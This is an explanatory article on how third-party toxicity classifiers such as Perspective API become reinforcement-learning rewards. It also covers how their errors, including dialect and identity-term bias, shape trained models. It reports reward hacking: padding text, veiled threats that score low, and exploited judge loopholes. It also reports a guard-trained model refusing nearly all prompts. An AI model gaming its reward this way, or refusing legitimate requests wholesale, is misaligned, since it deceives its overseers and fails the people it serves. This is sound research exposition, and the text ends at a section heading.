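# Inheriting the blind spots of third-party classifiers used as training rewards

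## How an outside classifier becomes a training reward

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually by giving each input a score. Language model developers often train with scores from a classifier that someone else built for a different job. Toxicity classifiers are the most common example. A company builds one to help newspapers moderate reader comments, and researchers later use its scores to train a language model to write less offensive text. Here, a third-party classifier is any scoring model that the training team neither built nor maintains.

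Using someone else's classifier saves a lot of work, but the trained model can inherit the classifier's errors. If the classifier gives high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in some dialect, training against those scores will push the model away from that dialect, even if nobody intended that. The model can also learn wording that scores well but is no less harmful, which researchers call reward hacking. And the classifier's owner can retrain it or shut it down, after which nobody can compute the score the model was trained on. The severity of these problems depends a good deal on how the score is used in training.

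### What Perspective returns

Much of the research concerns one classifier, Perspective API, a free web service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw released it in February 2017 to improve publishers' comment sections, and tested it with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw wanted to stop abuse from driving people out of online conversations, so it defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make readers leave the discussion.

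A program sends the service a string of text and gets back a number between 0 and 1 for each attribute it requests. Toxicity is the main attribute, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists six others: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit.

Perspective's score is meant to estimate how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, not how bad the text is. According to a copy of Perspective's documentation on ModsysML, three to ten paid raters tagged each training comment, and the training label was the share who tagged it as toxic, so six raters out of ten made a label of 0.6. A mild swearword that nearly all raters tag as toxic could therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half of them miss.

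Even reading the score as a probability is disputable. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) accepted this reading in *RealToxicityPrompts* because Jigsaw had calibrated the score to match observed frequencies. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real forum. For training, it probably matters more that the score does not measure severity. A reward works through differences between scores, and these differences reflect how likely a text is to offend, with no extra weight for grave harm.

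Jigsaw built these tools for comments that people write, with other people checking the results. The model card (a short fact sheet on a model) in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) lists Wikipedia and The New York Times as sources of training comments. The intended uses include helping human moderators and giving feedback to commenters, but the card rules out fully automated moderation. The project's research site, Conversation AI, gives the reason: "the models make too many errors". A training run uses the score directly to update the model, without a moderator checking it.

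Text from a language model is also a different kind of input. Gehman and two co-authors rated 100 web documents and 100 outputs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their judgments agreed with Perspective's on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the machine text, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. This was a small check by the researchers themselves, and Jigsaw has since replaced the model they tested. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the multilingual successor, whose main benchmarks again came from comments sent to the service. Jigsaw will close the service after December 31, 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*).

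### One training step

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scored attempts. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word). In each step, the policy samples a continuation of a prompt, such as the first half of a sentence. The training program sends the continuation to the classifier, receives a score, and converts it into a reward, the number that training is meant to increase. The program then updates the policy's parameters to make the tokens in well-rewarded outputs more probable and those in poorly rewarded outputs less probable. Over thousands of steps, the policy increasingly produces text that the classifier scores well.

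Developers can use an outside classifier as a training reward without access to its internals. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Sparse Rewards* that reinforcement learning can optimise a signal that has no usable gradient, so a remote service that returns only a number is enough. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, that number comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's preferences between responses. A borrowed classifier takes the reward model's place. Developers usually train a reward model on outputs from the policy or related models, whereas Jigsaw trained its Perspective classifier on forum comments. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this difference in their own use of Perspective in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*.

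Wu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both used the most direct conversion. For an output y,

reward = 1 − PERSPECTIVE(y).

On its own, this reward could lead the policy to a handful of bland phrases, or to broken text that happens to score low. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. Wu and colleagues subtract the following amount at each token:

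β × log(policy's probability of the token ÷ starting model's probability of the token).

The weight β scales the penalty. In a hypothetical case where β is 0.1 and training has raised a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.30, the penalty for that token is 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it is the same for removing insults as for removing a dialect if both changes shift the probabilities equally.

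Two algorithms for updating the policy recur in this literature, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO trains a second network to predict the reward from a partial output, updates the policy according to the difference between the actual and predicted rewards, and limits the size of each update. GRPO has no second network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*).

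### A worked example

A single reward for a whole output doesn't identify which words affected it. Wu and colleagues tried rewarding each sentence separately, calling Perspective after every one. The reward for a sentence is the toxicity score of the text before it minus the score of the text including it, so a sentence that raises the score gets a negative reward.

For example, a model might write, "The council met on Tuesday. Its new parking plan is idiotic. Several members asked for a second vote." The scores below are invented, and the empty text before the first sentence has a score of 0.

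| Text so far | Invented toxicity score | Reward for the newest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.05 | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 |
| Sentences 1 and 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 − 0.55 = −0.50 |
| Sentences 1 to 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15 |

The whole-output reward is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, and it arrives once, after the last token. The sentence rewards add up to −0.40, which is the whole-output reward less 1. The intermediate scores always cancel in the sum, so before any discounting both versions rank complete outputs in the same order. The sentence-level version changes which tokens get the credit and blame, and here most of the blame goes to the word "idiotic" and its neighbours. The blame would land there too if the second sentence were harmless and the classifier had misread it. The third sentence earns a bonus for being bland. If real scores fell like this whenever bland text followed an insult, a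 policy could recover reward by adding padding.

GRPO treats the same output differently. Suppose the policy samples three more continuations of the prompt, and the four rewards are 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 (also invented). The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.11, so the council text gets (0.60 − 0.75) ÷ 0.11, about −1.3, and becomes less probable. Its toxicity score of 0.40 is under the usual 0.5 cut-off for calling a text toxic, but it is the highest in this group. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences. Four outputs with toxicity scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 would produce practically the same four training signals, so differences that hardly matter when moderating comments can affect what a GRPO run learns.

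### RealToxicityPrompts and the published results

The prompts in both papers came from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. They scored sentences from a large collection of web text with Perspective, sampled 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Of the roughly 100,000 prompts, about 22,000 score 0.5 or more on their own.

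Gehman and colleagues also defined the two metrics that later papers copied. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and Perspective scores them all. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher. The small version of GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic prompts. Both metrics depend on the worst continuation, so they rise with the number sampled, and results from papers that sampled different numbers of continuations are not comparable.

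Wu and colleagues took the maximum over only four samples. Their starting model, GPT-2 Large, scored 0.192. PPO lowered this to 0.130 with the whole-output reward and to 0.081 with the sentence-level reward. The sentence-level reward also reduced fluency less, as measured by perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under another language model. Perplexity rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with the whole-output reward and to 9.77 with the sentence-level reward. These results are good evidence that PPO can lower a Perspective score efficiently. They are weaker evidence that human readers would find the text less toxic, because Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score.

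### Filtering, steering and reward

A classifier can guide a language model in three ways, and an error in the classifier does different damage in each.

Developers can filter data before training by scoring a collection of text and dropping whatever the classifier flags. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training data with Perspective, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Gehman and colleagues tested a version of this by training GPT-2 further on documents from the non-toxic part of a web corpus, and toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23. The classifier scores only existing text, mostly written by people, and the model isn't rewarded for fooling it. But if the classifier wrongly flags a kind of harmless writing, the model trains on less of that writing and gets worse at producing and understanding it.

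Steering is applied while the finished model generates text and does not change its parameters. The simplest method is to generate several outputs and keep the one with the lowest toxicity score. Other methods intervene at each token. PPLM, which Gehman and colleagues also tested, uses a toxicity classifier's gradients to shift GPT-2's internal activations as it generates. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell to 0.17, but this was measured with ten continuations per prompt instead of 25, which makes the result look better. Each output took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Steering can also suppress harmless text, and selection can pick an output that the classifier mistakenly gives a low toxicity score. But because the model's parameters are unchanged, its original behaviour returns when developers remove the steering.

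When the classifier serves as the reward, it scores the policy's own outputs, and training uses those scores to update the policy's parameters. Whatever the policy learns about the classifier therefore remains in the model after the classifier is removed. Each update shifts the policy toward high-reward text, and the classifier then scores new samples from the updated policy. Over many rounds, the policy can come to produce text unlike any forum comment. Only this use of the classifier creates the feedback that makes reward hacking a risk of training itself.

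The copy of Perspective's documentation on ModsysML recommends a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering training data, because lower thresholds "increase the potential for bias". The reward 1 − PERSPECTIVE(y) has no cut-off. A harmless sentence that scores 0.3 would pass the recommended filter, but as an output in training it gets a lower reward than one that scores 0.1.

*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) compares all three families on the same benchmark, tabulating toxicity scores for GPT-2 Large under fine-tuning, decoding (another name for steering) and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning methods score lowest, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.218 for PPO and 0.196 for Quark, against 0.314 for DExperts, which steers generation with separately trained guide models. However, the evidence on lost dialects comes largely from filtering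 and steering, so it may not apply to reinforcement learning.

### Other classifiers in the same role

Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a tutorial for the company's TRL training library, uses a Facebook hate-speech classifier rather than Perspective as the reward for training a language model to produce less toxic text. It uses Perspective to select the prompts, taking those in RealToxicityPrompts that score above 0.3. The reward is the classifier's raw logit for the label "neutral", which is its output before conversion to a probability. Hugging Face found that training ran more smoothly with the logit than with the probability. But a logit has no upper limit, so the policy can keep gaining reward long after the classifier is almost certain that the text is harmless.

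On 400 toxic prompts from a different dataset, mean toxicity fell from 0.188 to 0.092 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, but only from 0.170 to 0.151 for one with 6 billion. Hugging Face acknowledges known biases in toxicity classifiers and recommends checking detoxified models for fairness and diversity before use, but the tutorial doesn't include such a check.

More recent work uses GRPO and larger models. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to rewrite toxic sentences politely. The reward is the sum of a classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic and a measure of how close its meaning is to the original. The second term stops the policy from earning full reward with an irrelevant pleasantry. Yu and colleagues trained the toxicity classifier themselves, but the reward is calculated the same way as it would be with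 a third-party classifier.

Guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, now fill this role too. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a run in which Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, received a reward of 1 when the guard labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The same organisation developed both models, so this is also a first-party example, but any team could use the published guard the same way. In the mode without visible reasoning, the share of safe answers rose from 64.7% to 100%, as measured by WildGuard, a separate guard model, while refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so many of those refusals were reasonable, but refusing nearly everything was not necessary. Training with a second reward that also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals produced 98.1%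 safe answers with 5.3% refusals.

Under GRPO, a yes-or-no reward also gives no signal about safety when every output in a group gets the same verdict, because the rewards do not differ. Chen and colleagues found that in half of their groups, all eight responses were unsafe. By their formula, a policy that answers a given prompt safely 5% of the time will produce a mixed group of eight only about a third of the time. Graded scores like Perspective's rarely tie, so they nearly always give some signal, though it may be inaccurate.

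### Why people borrow, and how many do

The alternative is to pay people for feedback. For a separate question-answering task in the same paper, Wu and colleagues collected human feedback at an average of $1.65 and about six minutes per example. They collected none for detoxification because Perspective already existed. Hartmann and colleagues list its other attractions: no charge in nearly a decade of operation, answers in a tenth of a second, support for 18 languages, no preprocessing, and Google's name behind it. Its wide use then led more researchers to use it, since new methods had to report the same metric as old ones to be comparable.

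Free access was rate-limited. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, worked within a limit of one query per second. At that rate, scoring one output for each of Cao and colleagues' 85,000 training prompts would take almost a day, and scoring each sentence separately or sampling eight outputs per prompt would multiply the time. Jigsaw granted larger quotas on request, which made such training practical.

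It is harder to say how many teams have trained against Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, of which 18 are critiques. They sorted the other 223 into 83 that treat Perspective as a baseline for other classifiers, 50 that measure online discussion with it, 29 that filter training data and 61 that evaluate language models. They have no category for papers that use the score as a reward.

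## Theory: how a scoring error becomes a trained behaviour

A classifier that gives a harmless sentence a toxicity score of 0.4 instead of 0.1 does little damage if a moderator then reads the sentence. In training, the same error can make the sentence twenty or even four hundred times rarer in the model's output than an equally harmless one. The factor depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty, and can be calculated exactly for an idealised training run.

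### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty trades the average reward of the policy's outputs against the policy's distance from the starting model. That distance is the KL divergence: the average, over the policy's outputs, of log(policy's probability ÷ starting model's probability). The per-token charges that Wu and colleagues subtract add up to this logarithm for a whole text. Training therefore tries to maximise

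average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the starting probability of a text y and r(y) its reward. Now define a new distribution,

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(p*(y) ÷ p₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective for any policy q into

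β log Z − β × KL(q, p*).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so p* is the single best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains this proof. The result is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through statistical physics and control theory and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. The formula requires the average of exp(r ÷ β) under the starting model to be finite, which always holds for a bounded reward such as 1 − PERSPECTIVE(y).

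For two texts A and B, Z cancels:

p*(A) ÷ p*(B) = [p₀(A) ÷ p₀(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β).

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two equally harmless sentences, one in mainstream American English and one in African-American English (AAE). The classifier gives them toxicity scores of 0.1 and 0.4, so their rewards are 0.9 and 0.6. With β at 0.1, the first sentence becomes exp(3), or about 20, times as likely as the second. With β at 0.05, the ratio is exp(6), or about 400. If the model could write only these two sentences, the AAE sentence's share would fall from 50% to 4.7% in the first case and to 0.25% in the second.

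A smaller error also has a large effect when it applies to a whole dialect. Suppose 10% of the starting model's outputs are in a dialect, and the classifier adds 0.1 to the toxicity score of each but otherwise scores them like the rest. The dialect's share then falls to 3.9% with β at 0.1 and to 1.5% with β at 0.05. The KL penalty does not specially protect rare language. Cutting a dialect from 1% of outputs to 0.05% adds only about 0.008 to the KL divergence, compared with 0.50 for the milder case of the two-sentence example, so a developer who monitored only the total divergence would hardly notice.

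Real training departs from the formula in several ways. A run stops before it reaches the optimum, and it learns only from texts that the policy samples. All texts share the model's parameters, so making one AAE sentence less likely can do the same to others that the classifier never scored. Some algorithms also use a different penalty. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 Large by reinforcement learning with Perspective as the reward and a default β of 0.05. Their penalty measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction and their algorithm sorts samples into reward bands, so the factor of 400 doesn't apply. As expected, a higher β kept the text more fluent but left it slightly more toxic. The researchers also acknowledge that their trained models "inherit the biases and limitations of the API".

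Other recipes drop the penalty, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does for mathematics. As β approaches zero, p* puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, and even a tiny scoring gap determines which texts the model produces if training goes on long enough.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive makes harmless language rarer, as in the examples above, while a false negative leaves harmful language in place and can make it more common, because the reward is relative. The scores and shares in this example are invented, and β is 0.1.

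| Kind of text | Toxicity score | Share at the start | Share under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 0.2 | 95% | 97.2% |
| Open insults | 0.9 | 4% | 0.004% |
| Veiled threats that the classifier misses | 0.1 | 1% | 2.8% |

Open insults almost disappear, and the average toxicity score falls from 0.227 to 0.197. Harmful text as a whole falls from 5% to 2.8% of outputs. But veiled threats, which the classifier scores as the least toxic text of all, nearly triple.

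The two errors also call for different checks. Someone looking for bad outputs from the trained model could find the veiled threats but not the suppressed dialect, because the model no longer writes it. Detecting that loss requires comparing the trained model's outputs with the starting model's, or testing the trained model with prompts that invite the dialect.

### What GRPO does to a bias

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which compares each output's reward with those of other outputs for the same prompt, so any error that depends only on the prompt cancels. For example, if the classifier scores prompt and continuation together, and the word "Muslim" in the prompt adds 0.2 to the toxicity score of every continuation, the group average also shifts by 0.2 and the training signal doesn't change. Such an error doesn't change the KL-optimal policy either, because it cancels when the policy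 is divided by its normalising constant Z. If the word adds more to some continuations than to others, the error only partly cancels.

An error that depends on the response does not cancel, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify it. In each row below, a policy samples four continuations of one prompt, and only the last is in AAE. The scores are invented.

| Toxicity scores | Standard deviation | Signals for the first three | Signal for the AAE output |
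|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.130 | +0.58 each | −1.73 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 | 0.0043 | +0.58 each | −1.73 |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.31 | 0.141 | +1.43, +0.02, −1.40 | −0.05 |

When nothing else in the group varies, a gap of 0.01 pushes the AAE output down exactly as hard as a gap of 0.30. In the last row, where the other outputs differ a lot, the same error of 0.01 has almost no effect. Near-ties probably become more common as detoxification succeeds, because most outputs then score close to the minimum, so small biases would matter most late in a run.

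*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves the general result that shifting or rescaling a group's rewards leaves the signals unchanged. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two samples, the signals depend only on the sign of the gap between the rewards. Software often adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.0001 would weaken the signals in the second row by only about 2%.

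Experimental evidence suggests that the division does harm when rewards are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports GRPO runs on Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model as the reward. Removing the division raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference in mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards. The paper's explanation is that division magnifies meaningless differences between tightly clustered scores. The experiment concerned answer quality, not dialect. The problem could be worse for dialect, because random noise favours different outputs in different groups and much of it averages out over training, while a bias against a dialect pushes the same way every time.

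*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a gap of 0.01 stays small. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose standard deviation is zero, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). That rule helps little with a graded score like Perspective's, because the scores in the troublesome groups are nearly, but not exactly, tied.

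The division also weakens the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 with normalised rewards. If a group's standard deviation stayed at 0.1, dividing by it would have the same effect as multiplying β by 0.1, which gives a β of 0.004 on the raw score. This is only an approximation, because the standard deviation changes with the prompt, the samples and the policy. For that reason, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains, GRPO's average update generally differs from the gradient of the original objective, and p* does not describe exactly where GRPO ends up.

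### Why accuracy on human comments does not protect a reward

Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy on a fixed set of texts. Training changes which texts the classifier has to score by making high-scoring texts more common, including those that score highly by mistake.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's outputs is harmful but worded in a way that lowers its toxicity score to 0, while all other outputs score 0.3. A test set of 10,000 similar texts would contain about one such case, so the classifier could misjudge every one of them and still appear highly accurate. With β at 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of these harmful outputs by about 400, so they make up almost 4% of what it produces.

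A KL penalty is supposed to limit this. Liu and colleagues give the usual reasoning, which is that developers train a reward model on the reference policy's outputs, so its scores stay accurate while the policy stays close to the reference. They consider it safe to drop the penalty when a fixed rule checks the answers, since a rule does not become less accurate as the policy changes. Neither argument covers a borrowed toxicity classifier, because it is a learned model that was trained on other text. Its scores may be inaccurate even if the policy never moves away from the reference.

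The theoretically optimal policy can use any text with a non-zero starting probability, but a policy in training can be rewarded only for errors that it samples. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested this using GRPO without a KL penalty, with language models judging mathematical answers. Multiplying how often the starting policy produced a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepted it predicted which flaw the policy exploited first. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor. Developers therefore also need to know how often the starting policy produces each pattern, which an audit of the classifier alone does not measure.

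### The formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ be a policy's expected total under the proxy reward (the one used in training) and J₂ its expected total under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

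J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic only is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must follow a fixed plan. If the robot can also act at random, this proxy is hackable too, because it ranks cleaning only the attic, half of the time, above always cleaning only the kitchen. The first plan scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while the second scores 0 and is worth 1.

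Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable pairs of rewards are the norm. Across all policies, including those that act at random, a pair is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank every policy identically. Language models sample their outputs at random, so practically any toxicity classifier is hackable in this sense. The proof assumes a finite set of states and actions, which is reasonable for texts of limited length. The result shows only that some change of policy would raise one reward while lowering the other. It does not give the odds that training will make that change, which is why Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative.

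*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) offers a more practical test. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. By this test, the example with veiled threats is reward hacking if a veiled threat counts as three times as bad as an open insult, because the harm then rises from 7 to 8.3 units per hundred outputs. It is not reward hacking if the true reward depends only on the total amount of harmful text, because that total fell.

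Under both definitions, a model that stops writing AAE is reward hacking only if the true reward measures how well the model serves people who speak the dialect, as well as toxicity.

### How far a policy can push an imperfect reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves further from its starting point. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, an effect they called over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

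d × (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back at zero at d = exp(a/b). A policy therefore loses its entire gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it did best.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that, at a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. This suggests that, in that set-up, the penalty worked mainly by limiting how far the policy moved, which stopping early would also do.

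Later work has extended the curve. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain its early part. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a policy chooses among them using M pairwise comparisons. If the KL divergence is at most K, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

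σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The gain thus grows with the square root of K until the information in the comparisons runs out. More data raises this ceiling very slowly: with p at 1, going from one million comparisons to two million lifts it by about 2%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, this form fitted the results closely. The bound levels off but never turns down, so it accounts for the rise and the ceiling and not for the later fall.

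A developer can't use any of these results to find the peak for a borrowed classifier. The proxies were trained on the gold model's labels for the kind of responses the policies produced. Perspective's errors come from different texts and from its raters' habits, and may be systematic from the first step. Finding the peak would require an independent measure of harm, such as human ratings collected throughout the run.

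### Why a small loss gap can hide a strong bias

Researchers often test whether a model has lost language ability by measuring its loss, the average negative log probability per token that it gives to existing text. If detoxification raises the loss more on African American English (AAE) than on mainstream American English, the model has become worse at AAE in particular. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) proved that a model can become worse at AAE in particular without this larger rise in loss.

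Their proof concerns steering, specifically a filter that rejects finished outputs. The model writes a text x, the filter accepts it with probability c(x), and the model tries again after a rejection. The filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. The probability of ending up with x is then

p(x) × c(x) ÷ Z,

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. Since Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least ε, this probability is never less than ε × p(x). Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens, n, shows that the filter can raise the loss per token by at most

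−ln(ε) ÷ n.

Suppose a filter lets through only one in a hundred million texts about female actors. For texts of 500 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 18.4 ÷ 500, or 0.037. The unfiltered model in the same paper had a loss of 2.40, so the increase would be under 2%, even though the system would almost never write about a female actor. The increase is small because the filter's penalty applies once to the whole text, and the loss averages it over all the tokens. For a tweet of 20 tokens, the limit is 0.92 per token, so the bias could be much easier to detect from the loss.

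The bound is exact only for this kind of filter. Welbl and colleagues argue that filtering training data raises the same worry, because a model that perfectly imitated the filtered outputs would have the same small loss gap and the same bias. Actual training is imperfect and can produce larger gaps, as it did in their experiments. So although a large gap is good evidence of bias, a small gap is only weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

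A similar limit holds for the KL-optimal policy. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, exp(r ÷ β) is at least 1 and Z is at most exp(1 ÷ β), so no text's probability falls by more than a factor of exp(1 ÷ β). For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most 1 ÷ (βn), which is 0.02 when n is 500 and β is 0.1. The limit does not apply to unbounded rewards, such as the raw logit in Hugging Face's tutorial, or to training without a KL penalty.

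## Audits of toxicity classifiers: dialects, identity terms and languages

Given the scores of two texts, the formula for the best policy predicts how training will change their relative frequency. Researchers audit classifiers to find out which texts they misjudge and by how much. They send a classifier texts chosen in advance and look for patterns in its errors. An audit tests the classifier alone, without filtering, steering or reinforcement learning, so it can show what reward a policy would receive but not what the policy would learn from it.

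Auditors mostly use four designs. They fill a template such as "I am a ___ person" with different identity terms (words that name a social group). They compare texts that mean the same thing in two dialects or languages. They write functional test suites, in which each group of short cases checks one ability, such as recognising that a sentence containing "don't hate" is harmless. And they compare the classifier's verdicts with human labels on thousands of posts. Templates and matched texts isolate what changed the score, because the rest of the sentence stays the same, but few people write such sentences. Labelled posts are more realistic, but their labellers may have made the same mistakes as those who labelled the classifier's training data.

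### Identity terms and sampling bias

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), an influential template audit, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw tested a toxicity classifier they had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers inserted identity terms into templates to make 77,000 phrases, half of them toxic ("I hate all ___") and half harmless. The rate at which the classifier wrongly flagged harmless phrases varied widely between terms, whereas an unbiased classifier would have the same rate for every term.

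The cause was sampling bias. The training comments contained too many hostile uses of some words. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing the word was six times as likely as average to be toxic. The ratio was two for "Muslim" and below one for "heterosexual". In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and only about 270 comments used the word harmlessly. A classifier that raises the score whenever "gay" appears will therefore be right more often than wrong on this data, even if every label is correct. In a short sentence like "I am a gay man", nothing else lowers the score.

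AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common accuracy measure that can miss this bias. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Dixon and colleagues simulate a classifier that scores all comments about short people too high. Within each group, toxic comments still usually score higher than harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93 for comments about tall, average and short people. When the researchers pool the groups, harmless comments about short people score higher than many toxic comments about the others, and the AUC drops to 0.79. A policy that can choose which group to write about can exploit these differences between groups, so the pooled figure is the relevant one.

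Other researchers found similar gaps in Perspective itself. *Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, a 2019 paper, lists toxicity scores of 0.08 for "I am a person", 0.03 for "I am a tall person", 0.39 for "I am a blind person", 0.44 for "I am a deaf person" and 0.62 for "I am a person with mental illness". If a starting model were equally likely to write the first and last sentences, the KL-optimal policy with β at 0.1 would write the first about 220 times as often (exp(5.4)).

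In the largest test of this kind, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries in 2024 to five commercial services: Perspective and the moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud. In one experiment, they replaced a word for a marginalised group with its dominant counterpart and recorded the change in score. They used 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain, a dataset of short human-written posts.

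Most marginalised groups received higher scores than their counterparts, though some of the gaps were small. LGBTQIA+ terms had the largest gap overall, and all five services showed it. The average gap was 0.24 for "gay" but only 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Latinx terms mostly scored slightly lower than "white". This is also an error, because it could help abuse of Latinx people escape detection. The gaps were generally wider in harmless sentences, because hateful sentences already score near the maximum and an identity term can add little. The wider gaps are a problem for a training reward because most of what a language model writes is harmless.

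### African-American English and annotation bias

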